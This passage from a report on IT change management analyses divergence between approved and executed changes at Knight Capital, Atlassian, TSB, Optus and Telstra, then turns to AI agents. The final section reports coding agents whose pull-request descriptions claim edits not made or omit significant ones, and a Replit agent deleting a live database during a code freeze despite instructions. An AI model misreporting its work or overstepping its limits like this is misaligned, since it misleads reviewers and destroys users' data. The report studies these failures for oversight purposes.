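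The change was to SMARS, a program that split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. Knight intended new code on the SMARS servers to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg, so that from 1 August a "yes" would switch on the new function instead.

The SEC does not cite a change request or an approval. It found that Knight had no written procedures for installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them. An investigator can therefore compare the servers with what Knight intended to do, but not with a signed document.

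From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to the last of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. That server still had Power Peg and lacked the new function. The change was only partly implemented, as when a firewall upgrade stops after the first firewall.

The omission did no harm for several days. On 1 August orders for the new programme began to arrive, and seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customer's order. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over four million trades, or about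 19,000 for each order.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers went back to using Power Peg, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

The old code had presumably been safe until then only because no orders carried the flag. To return to a safe state, Knight would have had to remove the new code and stop the flagged orders. A change advisory board that asked for a rollback plan might well have accepted "reinstall the previous version", which is roughly what the staff did.

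According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server. This would have been a form of dual control in which the second person checks the work itself. The checker would have needed to inspect all eight servers, because an installation log might have shown seven successes and no failures. Software could also have compared the servers with each other. They were all supposed to run the same code, so the mismatch would have been obvious even without a record of the approved change.

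Installing code in stages can expose faults before the code reaches every machine, but it did not help Knight. The exchange's programme had not yet opened, so the new function probably had no real orders to process. Knight had a better chance to catch the problem on the morning the programme opened, before trading began at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

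Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of the incident. Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to the markets.

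The missed server started the incident, but the size of the loss also depended on Knight's trading controls. The account in which the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that would stop the trading. With an automatic cut-off, the same divergence might have cost Knight a tiny fraction of what it lost.

### Atlassian: the right command with the wrong list

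Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. It had built the functions of an older app, Insight, into one of its main products, so the separate app was no longer needed. One team asked another to delete the old app from the sites of customers who still had it. Atlassian uses "site" to mean the container for all the products a customer uses.

On 5 April 2022 the second team ran a script to do this. In its review of the outage, Atlassian (2022) describes a "communication gap" between the teams. The first team had supplied the identifiers of the customers' whole sites instead of the identifiers of the apps on those sites. The deletion service accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the matching app or site without a warning. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

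Unlike Knight, Atlassian had put the change through several checks.

A colleague had reviewed the script, but Atlassian's standard peer review focused on which endpoint (an address at which a program accepts a particular kind of request) the script called and how it called it. The script called the right deletion endpoint in the right way. Whether this deleted an app or a site depended entirely on the identifiers, and the review did not include looking up what they belonged to. If the two kinds of identifier look alike, even a reviewer who read every line could have missed the mistake.

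Staff had also run the script on a trial system. The customers' identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not show what the script would delete when given them.

The team then piloted the script on 30 live sites, where it deleted only Insight. But the team had obtained the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding, and they were the correct ones for the app. The next run used the same script with a different kind of list. The mistake was in this new list, but all the earlier checks had tested the script. Looking up a single identifier from the list would probably have exposed the mistake.

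Atlassian's monitoring did not raise an alarm, because the script had deleted the sites through a standard process. The first customer complaint came at 07:46, eight minutes after the script started. At a steady pace, the script would have deleted about 300 sites by then. Staff confirmed the connection between the complaint and the script at 08:53, which was 52 minutes after the script finished.

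Atlassian's chief technology officer had earlier described another mistake, as quoted in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. He wrote that the script could either mark something for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete it permanently, and that the team had used "the wrong execution mode". The later review lists two problems, the misunderstanding and the lack of a warning, but not the mode. If the earlier account is right, the work departed from the plan in two ways, and the wrong mode may have prolonged the outage more than the misunderstanding did.

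Whether the deletions departed from the approved change again depends on which document counts as the approval. The request was to remove one app, but the script that passed peer review contained the site identifiers, and the team ran it as written. If the script was the approval, the case belongs with the outages at the Australian telephone companies Optus and Telstra, where the written procedure or the record was wrong. The request seems the better standard, because the reviewers did not know the script would delete whole sites and so can hardly have approved the deletions.

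Some customers were without their products for up to 14 days. Atlassian could easily restore one site, but it had no process for restoring hundreds at once. It first created a new site for each customer and copied the old data into it, which took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch. At that rate the work would have taken three weeks. Staff then found a way to reuse the old identifiers, which removed over half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours per site. More than 450 support engineers helped check the results.

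The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators. Most affected customers could not use the normal form to report the problem, because the form required the address of a working site. No customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete things and would soon add a delay before any site deletion took effect. A delay helps even if reviewers keep missing wrong identifiers, because customers have time to complain while the site still exists.

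### TSB: one data centre out of two

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had been paying its former owner, Lloyds, to run its computer systems. In April 2018 it moved to a new platform built by SABIS, the IT subsidiary of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The move went badly and was investigated by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the decisions in detail.

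TSB approved a design with two data centres that would share the work, each able to carry on alone if the other failed. It also approved a test plan that included a performance test of both centres running together, to confirm that the platform could handle the expected number of customers. At a testing forum meeting on 28 February 2018, someone suggested using only one centre, but TSB decided to keep to the plan. On 18 April the board considered a recommendation to go ahead, supported by a 972-page memo. It handed the final approvals to a sub-committee, which gave them over the next four days.

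The test did not happen as planned. Cash machines and some other services were already running on the new platform, and a test of both centres would have taken the machines out of service for three or four hours. After the February meeting, SABIS again proposed testing only one centre, and TSB agreed. TSB made this decision informally, outside the forum, and nobody documented it or reported it to a higher committee.

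TSB's two data centres were "configured inconsistently despite having been specified to be identical" (TSB, 2019). Staff had reasoned that if one centre could handle the load, two would manage easily. That would have been a fair conclusion about capacity if the centres had been set up identically and had worked together correctly.

When a customer logged in to the mobile app, a device called a global load balancer sent the login to one of the two data centres, which opened a session for that customer. The customer's next request should have gone to the same centre, but it sometimes went to the other, which had no session for them. The app then told them that their session had expired. A mistake in the settings of the component that checked customers' credentials made this worse. A test on one data centre could not have revealed the problem, because every request would have gone to that centre.

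The regulators differ slightly on whether the full test would have found the fault. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) considers it likely. The PRA writes only that TSB lost an opportunity to potentially identify some of the configuration problems.

TSB could also have compared the data centres with their design, but the FCA found that TSB had not obtained the necessary documents. TSB had agreed that SABIS would supply configuration documents instead of design documents, although nobody could use these to verify that SABIS had built the infrastructure to the original design. In February 2018 TSB decided that it did not need all of the configuration documents either. It did not check its suppliers' settings itself because the task was large and expensive and seemed unlikely to reveal an error in a single line. As with Knight's servers, comparing the two centres with each other might have been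 cheaper, though staff would have had to separate harmful differences from legitimate ones, such as network addresses.

The last chance to notice the reduced test came on 17 April, the day before the board met. That afternoon, staff circulated a 65-page report of the test results. It mentioned that the tests had used only one data centre, but presented this as a reason to expect better performance from the live system. A two-page summary followed at 17:19, and heads of department relied on it when they certified that their parts of the bank were ready. According to the PRA, neither document mentioned any risk from testing only one centre.

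TSB's chief executive at the time, Paul Pester, later said the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", as quoted in Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). He had an interest in saying so, but the PRA also found that nobody had escalated the decision.

TSB's board commissioned its own investigation from the law firm Slaughter and May. In passages quoted by Tech Monitor, the lawyers traced the problem to an earlier decision by TSB and SABIS to run this type of test on the live platform, where the need to protect the services already using it "constrained the kinds of testing that could be done". The board disagreed with parts of the report and thought it did not fully reflect the role of the inconsistent data centres. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM had also pointed to the lack of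 a test environment with both centres running. TSB noted that IBM wrote this after three days' work and had not validated it.

TSB is a less straightforward example of divergence than Knight, because different comparisons give different answers:

| What to compare | Did they agree? | What kind of problem this was |
|---|---|---|
| The specification and the finished data centres | No | Divergence |
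| The test plan and the tests | No | A weak basis for approval |
| The board's decision and the move itself | Yes, as far as the regulators' accounts show | None |

Cutting the test meant that the board approved the move on weaker evidence than its own plan called for, though it did not alter a live system. The data centres had already diverged from their specification before the board voted. Engineers transferred the data on the approved weekend, and TSB reports that every account arrived correct "to the penny". Anyone comparing that weekend's work with the board's decision would have found little wrong with it. TSB is therefore mainly a case of poorly informed approval, made dangerous by an earlier divergence that the missing test might have exposed.

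TSB also departed from its plan in ways that the board knew about. It did not keep to three of the plan's 15 guiding principles. For example, it ran out of time for a separate phase in which staff would repeat earlier tests to make sure that later code had not broken anything. Managers presented a paper on these departures on 10 April. The board had a chance to challenge them, unlike the single data centre, and the PRA criticised it for not doing so.

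Customers had trouble with the app, the website, the telephone service and all 550 branches, and TSB did not return to normal until December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints about the incident and had paid £32.7 million in redress. TSB put its total costs at £330.2 million, including fraud and lost income, and provisionally recovered £153.0 million of this from SABIS. About 80,000 customers switched their accounts away from TSB in 2018, although around 140,000 opened accounts or switched to it. The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

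One missing test cannot explain all of this. The regulators also found problems with coding and capacity. Some faults in the branches and call centres were separate, but they became much more visible when customers who could not log in started to telephone or queue instead.

### Why incidents give no rate

Investigators examined these three changes because they ended badly, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a technician can miss one server in eight without anyone noticing, or that a script can pass a review, a test and a pilot and still delete the wrong thing.

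Knight's technicians may have missed a server once in ten years or several times a year. If they had missed one before, its old code probably worked well enough that nobody noticed. This omission might also have been harmless if the new code had not reused an old flag.

Investigating every incident, and not just the famous ones, would still not produce a rate. Suppose that a share *d* of all changes diverge from their approvals. Of those, a share *h*₁ cause an incident, while among the changes that match their approvals the share is *h*₀. The share of incidents that involve a divergence is then:

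*d* × *h*₁ / (*d* × *h*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *h*₀)

Investigators can measure this share, but they cannot work back to *d* without knowing how dangerous each kind of change is. Take two invented banks, both with the 1.6% incident rate that the FCA found in its sample of firms:

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes that diverged | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (2%) |
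| Incidents from those changes | 80 (4% of them) | 80 (40% of them) |
| Changes that matched their approvals | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Incidents from those changes | 80 (1% of them) | 80 (0.8% of them) |
| Share of incidents that involved a divergence | 50% | 50% |

Investigators at both banks would record 160 incidents and find a divergence from the approved change in half of them, even though engineers at the first bank diverge ten times as often as those at the second.

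Published investigations are an even narrower selection, because either a regulator has to take an interest or the company has to decide to publish, as Atlassian did. A company that investigates itself also chooses what to include, and its explanation can change, as the account of the script's execution mode did within a few weeks.

Investigators also examine failed changes much more closely than anyone examines successful ones. The PRA traced TSB's decisions through years of committee papers and found many departures from the plan. It might have found nearly as many if it had examined a smooth migration as closely. Without that comparison, a list of departures is weak evidence that departures generally cause failures, although an investigation can show how one caused a particular failure, as it did at Knight.

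The same problem affects claims about which checks work. Knight had no second reviewer, and the SEC thought one could have prevented the loss. Atlassian's reviewer looked at the script and missed the error. Neither case shows how often a second person catches a mistake, because if a reviewer notices that the eighth server is missing the code and the technician copies it over, there is no incident to investigate.

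## Incident investigations where the written procedure or the record was wrong

At Knight Capital, a colleague with a list of the eight servers could have spotted the one the technician missed. At two Australian telephone companies, Optus and Telstra, a similar check would have found nothing wrong. Callers there lost service even though the engineers, as far as the published accounts show, followed their method of procedure.

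### Optus: a precaution that blocked emergency calls

In September 2025, Nokia was upgrading eighteen firewalls for Optus under a contract to run parts of the Optus network. Fifteen upgrades had gone well, according to Lorin Hochstein's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025). While preparing for the sixteenth, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, an engineer locked a gateway that carried phone calls. Ordinary calls soon went through another route, but most calls to Triple Zero (000, Australia's emergency number) did not. The problem lasted almost 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

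Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company NBN, and Optus published it on 18 December 2025. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, has reproduced a detailed account of the review from the trade newsletter CommsDay. Schott found at least ten mistakes, most of them made before work on the gateway began.

Firewalls of the type at Regency Park do not normally need special preparation. Staff had upgraded six others in the same programme, most recently on 4 September, without locking a gateway. But an Optus engineer at a remote briefing on 8 September assumed that staff had to isolate this one first. The engineer checked with a colleague and approved the isolation on 15 September, "to err on the side of caution". Some of the network engineers who might have objected had missed the planning meetings.

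iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* quotes a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in which Optus explained why locking a gateway is dangerous on its own. Staff are supposed to redirect traffic before they apply any lock, because otherwise the network keeps sending calls to a gateway that will not pass them on. This includes a soft lock, the milder version, which stops new calls but lets existing ones continue.

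Isolating the firewall safely therefore required two steps, a diversion and then a lock. Optus's change request clearly asked Nokia only for the lock. Doing both steps would have been safe, and so would doing neither, judging by the six earlier upgrades.

### Three reviewers and a "no impact" rating

On 17 September, the day before the work, Nokia staff chose a method of procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, although staff had used a newer one at the same exchange a few weeks earlier. Three Nokia employees reviewed the old method and none noticed the missing step. According to TelSoc, Nokia also confirmed with Optus that it should lock the gateway and gave notice that work would begin that night. Nokia received no response, presumably to the notice.

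If each of the three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of noticing the omission, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But if the reviewers only compared the method with the request, adding a fourth or fifth would not have helped, because both documents called for a lock and neither clearly called for a diversion. To catch the omission, someone had to know the rule about diverting traffic first and think of it while reading.

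Nokia rated the change as both urgent and "no impact", a combination that Schott considered unjustified. The equipment register also listed the firewall as low risk. As a result, the change did not go through a deeper engineering review or scrutiny by the senior change advisory board. Perhaps the rating carried over from the six earlier upgrades, for which it would have been fair. The board might also have missed the omission, but an experienced member could have asked why this upgrade needed a lock when the last six had not.

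Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight on 18 September, but the upgrade was not due until after midnight on the 19th. The calls failed because of this preparation, before the upgrade had begun. Schott found no explanation for splitting the job over two nights. If Nokia had done both steps in a single session, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours.

### The checks after the lock

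The first alert came within minutes, and Nokia staff attributed it to the planned work. A second came about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether it was related to the firewall, but nobody investigated further. Schott called it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of planned work. Hochstein replies that engineers often get ambiguous signals, and that Schott's review does not show whether these alerts were ambiguous. Engineers expect some alerts during maintenance, though a real fault is also most likely then.

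Staff then did the post-change checks but missed that the rate of failed calls was rising when it should have been falling. Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told reporters that the company's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the change, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. He added that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls. Schott found that Optus's existing monitoring combined results from the whole country, which hid a failure in a few states.

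Telstra, which runs the platform that receives Triple Zero calls, did not notice the Optus outage either. According to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, the company said that 66 extra calls from other networks, spread over 14 hours and several states, were too few to stand out.

Five customers rang Optus between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm and accurately reported that they could not reach Triple Zero. The operators followed a written script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and they escalated none of the reports.

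Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm, and service returned within minutes.

An older change probably made the outage worse. Following concerns from the regulator, Optus had cut a timer from 600 seconds to 10 to help certain Google phones retry after a failed emergency call. The timer controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect such a call. During the outage, the shorter timer seems to have made phones less likely to switch to another company's network. Optus has since restored the timer to 600 seconds. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that staff implemented the shorter timer incorrectly. They may have made exactly the change that managers approved, which then did harm in circumstances nobody had in mind.

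### The failed calls and the court case

Emergency call attempts came from 605 different phone numbers, a figure that some reports wrongly give as the number of failures. Of these, 150 connected, 66 through another company's network and 84 by another path within Optus. The other 455 (75%) never connected. A few of the numbers may have belonged to automatic devices, such as the public defibrillator boxes that place a call when opened.

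Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* links the outage to two deaths. The first reports linked it to four, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry's regulator, took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court in July 2026 (Cyber Daily, *ACMA takes Optus to court over 2025 Triple Zero failures*, 2026). ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 contraventions of Optus's duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the right destination. It is seeking penalties and a declaration that Optus broke the law. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million in total, though courts rarely impose the maximum for every count. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023.

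Both duties concern the calls rather than the change. As ACMA describes them, Optus could have followed every written step and still been in breach. According to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), the regulator also directed Optus in late 2025 to explain how it tests for outages before it changes a system.

### Did anyone break the process?

iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade* reported that Rue blamed "a deviation from established processes". Schott agreed, writing that "the correct process was not followed" and that only carelessness and a lack of discipline could explain the mistakes. She later told senators that Optus had a "culture of carelessness", according to Australian senator Sarah Henderson's page *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero*.

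Hochstein argues from Schott's own evidence that staff followed the process exactly. Schott lists the use of the wrong method during the work as a separate mistake. Hochstein considers this the worst item on her list, because the engineer correctly carried out steps that colleagues had selected and reviewed.

The two sides mean different things by "process". Hochstein is right about the engineer who applied the lock, because the engineer followed the 2022 method. Schott and Rue are right that the planning went wrong, because that method did not match Optus's general rule that staff must divert traffic before a lock. In this kind of divergence, an engineer faithfully follows steps that someone else wrote wrongly.

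The Optus work didn't diverge from the change request either, because Optus asked for a lock and got one. At Atlassian, by contrast, staff asked for the removal of one app, and the script deleted whole sites. The Optus work differed only from the intention, which was presumably to upgrade a firewall without cutting anybody off.

Hochstein goes too far when he writes that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow a process. Rating a change as "no impact" when it locks a gateway would break most companies' rules, and so would leaving an alert uninvestigated. Schott wrote that staff at both companies had skipped, ignored or failed to check parts of the process properly. It is hard to tell how many of the ten mistakes broke a rule without seeing the companies' rules.

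His other criticism is more serious. Schott wrote that Nokia chose the 2022 method "for reasons that are unclear", and Hochstein objects that she judged the engineers without finding out how they normally work. Perhaps the old method came up first in a search, or the newer one's title suggested that it covered a different kind of firewall. Nokia could fix the first problem by deleting old files, but that might not fix the second. A finding that staff were careless doesn't help Optus choose the right fix.

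Schott and Hochstein disagree less than this suggests. Schott also looked at the contract, which Optus had handled in a transactional way, and Hochstein praises that part of the review. Schott thought that poor morale in Nokia's offshore operations might discourage staff from challenging errors. Internal audits, Schott found, had already identified many of the problems, but the auditors lacked the standing to get them fixed.

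Optus's chairman promised financial penalties and, in appropriate cases, dismissals. The company is also bringing Nokia's work in-house faster than planned and hiring 150 people, partly to overhaul its procedures. The overhaul is more relevant to this outage because dismissals alone would leave a bad method in the library, where other engineers could still use it.

### Telstra: a clock that restarted in 2006

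At 2:50 am on 8 July 2026, technicians at Telstra finished work on a time server at an exchange in Melbourne. A time server sends the time to other machines using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). One of the server's backup power feeds had failed, so the technicians replaced its chassis, the housing that holds the electronics. When they switched it back on, its GPS card supplied a date in 2006. Parts of the mobile network accepted this date, so security certificates became invalid and phones failed to connect.

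GPS satellites broadcast the current week as a number from 0 to 1,023, then start again from 0. Each receiver has to work out which cycle the number belongs to. Telstra's card lacked a software update it needed to do this, and when it restarted, it used the previous cycle. Counting back 1,024 weeks from 8 July 2026 gives 22 November 2006.

Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told senators that the initial fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions on the mobile network at its peak. The corrected text of *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* gives 59,321 emergency calls that connected and 611 that failed, or about 1%. Telstra had first reported 58,835 and 604, and had put the start of the outage at 3:38 am. Brady knew of no life-threatening consequences.

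*Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (Technology Audit Partners, 2026) traces the causes of the outage back to 2020, but the important change took place in October 2025. Telstra (2026) released the findings of this outside investigation on 2 September.

### The workaround of October 2025

Engineers rank clocks by how many steps they are from a reference, such as an atomic clock or GPS. The reference is stratum 0. A server that reads it directly is stratum 1, a server that gets its time from that one is stratum 2, and so on. Telstra had designed the Melbourne server to be stratum 3, taking its time from a stratum 2 server in Sydney.

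It once had a second time source, a stratum 2 server in Melbourne. In 2020 Telstra replaced the equipment, and the new model could not pass the time between two servers in the same chassis. In *Thoughts on the July 8th Telstra outage report*, Hochstein (2026) found no explanation for this limit in the findings and guesses from an old manual that it was a security feature. The upgrade also let each server choose any time source it could find, including equipment that was supposed to get the time from that server.

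By October 2025 the Melbourne server was losing its connection to Sydney several times a day. An incident report recorded that the server had become stratum 5, a sign that it was getting its time from further down the chain. Staff did not recognise what this meant. To stop the dropouts, they connected the server to its own GPS card, which had been a manual backup since 2020.

Technology Audit Partners found no evidence that anyone reviewed the design or the configuration before this change. Brady called it an intentional design change that staff had not properly documented. At the Senate hearing in July, she said Telstra still had to establish who had authorised it, according to another CommsDay account, reproduced by TelSoc (2026). The published findings do not settle this, so it may have been an unauthorised change or an emergency change whose paperwork nobody finished. Staff were working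 on a reported incident, but reporting an incident is not the same as approving a particular repair.

The missing record also affected the decision about the GPS software. Telstra had received a notice about the date problem in 2022 and judged the update unnecessary because the server did not use the card as its main source. That judgment was reasonable until the server began to rely on the card in October 2025, but Telstra did not revisit it. Its local supplier sent a reminder in January 2026. Anyone who looked up the documented design at that point would probably have decided again that the update could wait.

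The workaround caused no outage for nine months. The card apparently kept the correct date until it lost power, so the fault appeared only when someone restarted it.

### The right procedure for a different machine

Brady told senators that the maintenance team had "followed the correct procedures". She said the problem was that the October change was missing from the documents, so the team did not know how the server would behave when it restarted. No published document includes the method of procedure or a log of the team's actions, so outsiders cannot check whether the team followed the procedure.

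Technology Audit Partners saw the method and judged it "insufficient for this change". It lacked critical detail, and its technical review was inadequate. Staff did not check beforehand what equipment and software they would be working on. The investigators do not accuse the technicians of departing from the steps, and it seems that Telstra's team correctly followed the designated procedure but that the procedure was wrong.

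Telstra's planning was better than Optus's in one respect, because Telstra correctly gave its change the highest risk rating, level 5. But it still approved the work locally, without senior review. Optus's change had also missed senior review, because its risk rating was too low.

In the firewall upgrade described earlier, a colleague altered the system after the board had approved the method. At Telstra, the alteration came about nine months before the work, so the method was probably already wrong when the approvers agreed to it. Approving it again on the morning of the work would not have helped if they had read the same documents.

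Telstra had no baseline for its time servers. The investigators found no configuration record "other than the device itself", so there was nothing to compare the device with. Even a baseline copied from the live server, including the unapproved setting, would have been better than none. The July team didn't know that the server took its time from a GPS card, and they could have learned this from the baseline. They would still have had to connect it with a supplier's notice from 2022, and the investigators thought Telstra had too few engineers who understood NTP.

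Poor records also slowed the recovery. Large numbers of mobile network alarms began at 4:20 am, but the support staff could not find out what had been changed that night or whom to call. The two main NTP engineers had gone on a compulsory rest break. Only a few people checked the time servers' alarms, and only during business hours. Telstra isolated the server at 7:11 am, more than four hours after the restart.

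### What each comparison would have found

| Comparison | Optus | Telstra |
|---|---|---|
| The actions with the method | No difference | No difference, by Telstra's account |
| The method with the request | Probably none: a lock in both, no clear diversion in either | Probably none: replace the chassis and restart the server |
| The method with the live system | Calls still going to the gateway that the engineer was about to lock | A server that relied on a GPS card without its update |
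| The live system with the documented design | Not the cause of the outage | The October change |
| The result with the intention | Emergency calls failing | A date in 2006 |

In both cases, a second person checking off each step as it was done would have passed the work. Even under NIST's stricter form of dual control, two skilled engineers could have decided that the work at Optus matched its approval, because Optus had approved a lock.

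The easiest way to catch Optus's mistake would have been to compare the new request with the one for the 4 September upgrade. The main difference should have been the lock. A reviewer who saw it would naturally have questioned it, and then either the lock would have been dropped or the diversion added. Auditors compare program code in the same way. The technique suits plans for a job that staff have done several times, but works less well for a change that nobody has made before.

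At Telstra, someone could have caught the problem in October by comparing the live server with its approved changes. Software that monitored the time source setting would have found a new source with no matching change request. In July, the technicians could have checked the server before switching it off and asked why a stratum 3 clock had become stratum 1.

Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* includes more laboratory testing of network changes among the company's remedies, but a rehearsal might not have helped in this case. If staff had built a copy of the Melbourne server from the documents, it would have taken its time from a stratum 2 server and probably restarted with the right date. Laboratory staff have to copy the live configuration, or the test will repeat any mistakes in the records.

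### Testing the result

Both companies could also have found their faults immediately after the work. At Telstra, a technician could have compared the server's date with a wristwatch. The wrong date was already spreading, but phone users did not begin to lose service until about 4 am, so Telstra would have had over an hour to disconnect the server.

Technology Audit Partners recommends that every method of procedure include a step to verify that the service works again. Checking whether an engineer followed the method would then be more useful, because following it would include testing the result. But the method must specify the right test. After the lock at Optus, an ordinary call would soon have gone through on another gateway, and only an emergency call from the affected area could have shown the fault.

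Even the right kind of test can miss a fault that affects few calls. Telstra's staff made test calls to Triple Zero during the outage, and these succeeded. If each call had the outage's average 1% chance of failing, 20 test calls would all get through about 82% of the time, so Telstra needed to check the clock itself. At Optus, about three quarters of the attempts failed. Three test calls would all get through only about one time in 64, so a few calls after midnight would very probably have exposed the fault.

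An auditor who compared the engineers' actions with their methods would count the Optus lock as a change carried out as approved, even though Rue and Schott both blamed a failure to follow the process. On Telstra's account, the auditor would count its July work the same way. The October workaround is the clearest divergence of the three, but a sample drawn from the tickets could not include it if staff never filed a change request.

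## AI agents that carry out approved changes

Some organisations now use AI agents to carry out approved changes. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems, for example by running commands or editing code. After a person approves a task and the agent does it, somebody should check that the agent did what the person approved. Auditors of IT changes already make very similar checks, so their methods are a good starting point.

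There is much less direct evidence about agents than about engineers. Most of it comes from one large study of how accurately coding agents describe their own edits and from a few incidents in which an agent did something nobody wanted.

### Descriptions and code in 23,247 pull requests

A pull request is a proposed set of edits to a program, with a title and a description. Someone reviews it before the edits go into the main copy. When a coding agent makes the edits, it usually writes the description too. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) searched 23,247 pull requests by five agents for descriptions that did not match the code. All the pull requests came from fairly popular public projects on GitHub.

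Because there were too many pull requests to read, the researchers scored each one from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed (30% of the total score), whether the agent edited the kinds of file the description mentions (40%), and whether the wording suited the type of task (30%). For example, a description that mentions new tests would lose marks if no test file had changed. The researchers treated any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it.

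The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers also read 600 pull requests, and their reported accuracy figures imply that they found 42 clear mismatches. The score correctly flagged 23 of these, missed 19 and wrongly flagged eight other pull requests. If it catches the same proportion of mismatches in the full set, the true rate is about 2.4%. If mismatches are as common among unflagged pull requests in the full set as among those in the sample, the rate is about 4.6%. Both estimates are uncertain because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, but 2% to 5% seems a fair guess.

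| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged as mismatched | Accepted if flagged | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Overall, reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, but this gap may overstate how well they spot mismatches. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and reviewers accepted only eight of those. Many were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty edits and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents together, reviewers accepted about 62% of the flagged pull requests and just over 80% of the others. Mismatches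 were still linked to rejection after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the edit.

The researchers also sorted 432 partial or clear mismatches into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it contained only placeholder or generic text. Omissions worry a change manager most because the undescribed edits still go live. A claimed edit that was never made usually does less damage, unless it was a security fix that people now believe is in place.

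People write inaccurate descriptions too. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents' notes on individual edits matched the code slightly better (a similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched those notes slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), agents' descriptions were on average a little closer in meaning to the code than people's. These results give little reason to think that agents are worse at describing their work. However, similarity scores cannot settle the question, because an accurate account of 200 altered lines would score well even if it omitted one deleted firewall rule.

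These studies compared each agent's description of its edits with its code, but none measured whether the agent did what it was asked to do. An agent told to correct a date could rewrite the login page, describe the new page accurately and get a high score. The 1.7% is a rate of divergence between approved and implemented changes only if a reviewer approves the edits after reading just the description, which then serves as the change request. The figures also predate the agents in use in late 2026, which may do better or worse.

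### Replit: an instruction to ask first

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway, according to posts by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces.

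No approval covered the deletion, so it was an unauthorised change. It was easy to classify because any change during a freeze is a divergence. But the freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the database, just as an engineer with a permanent administrator password would.

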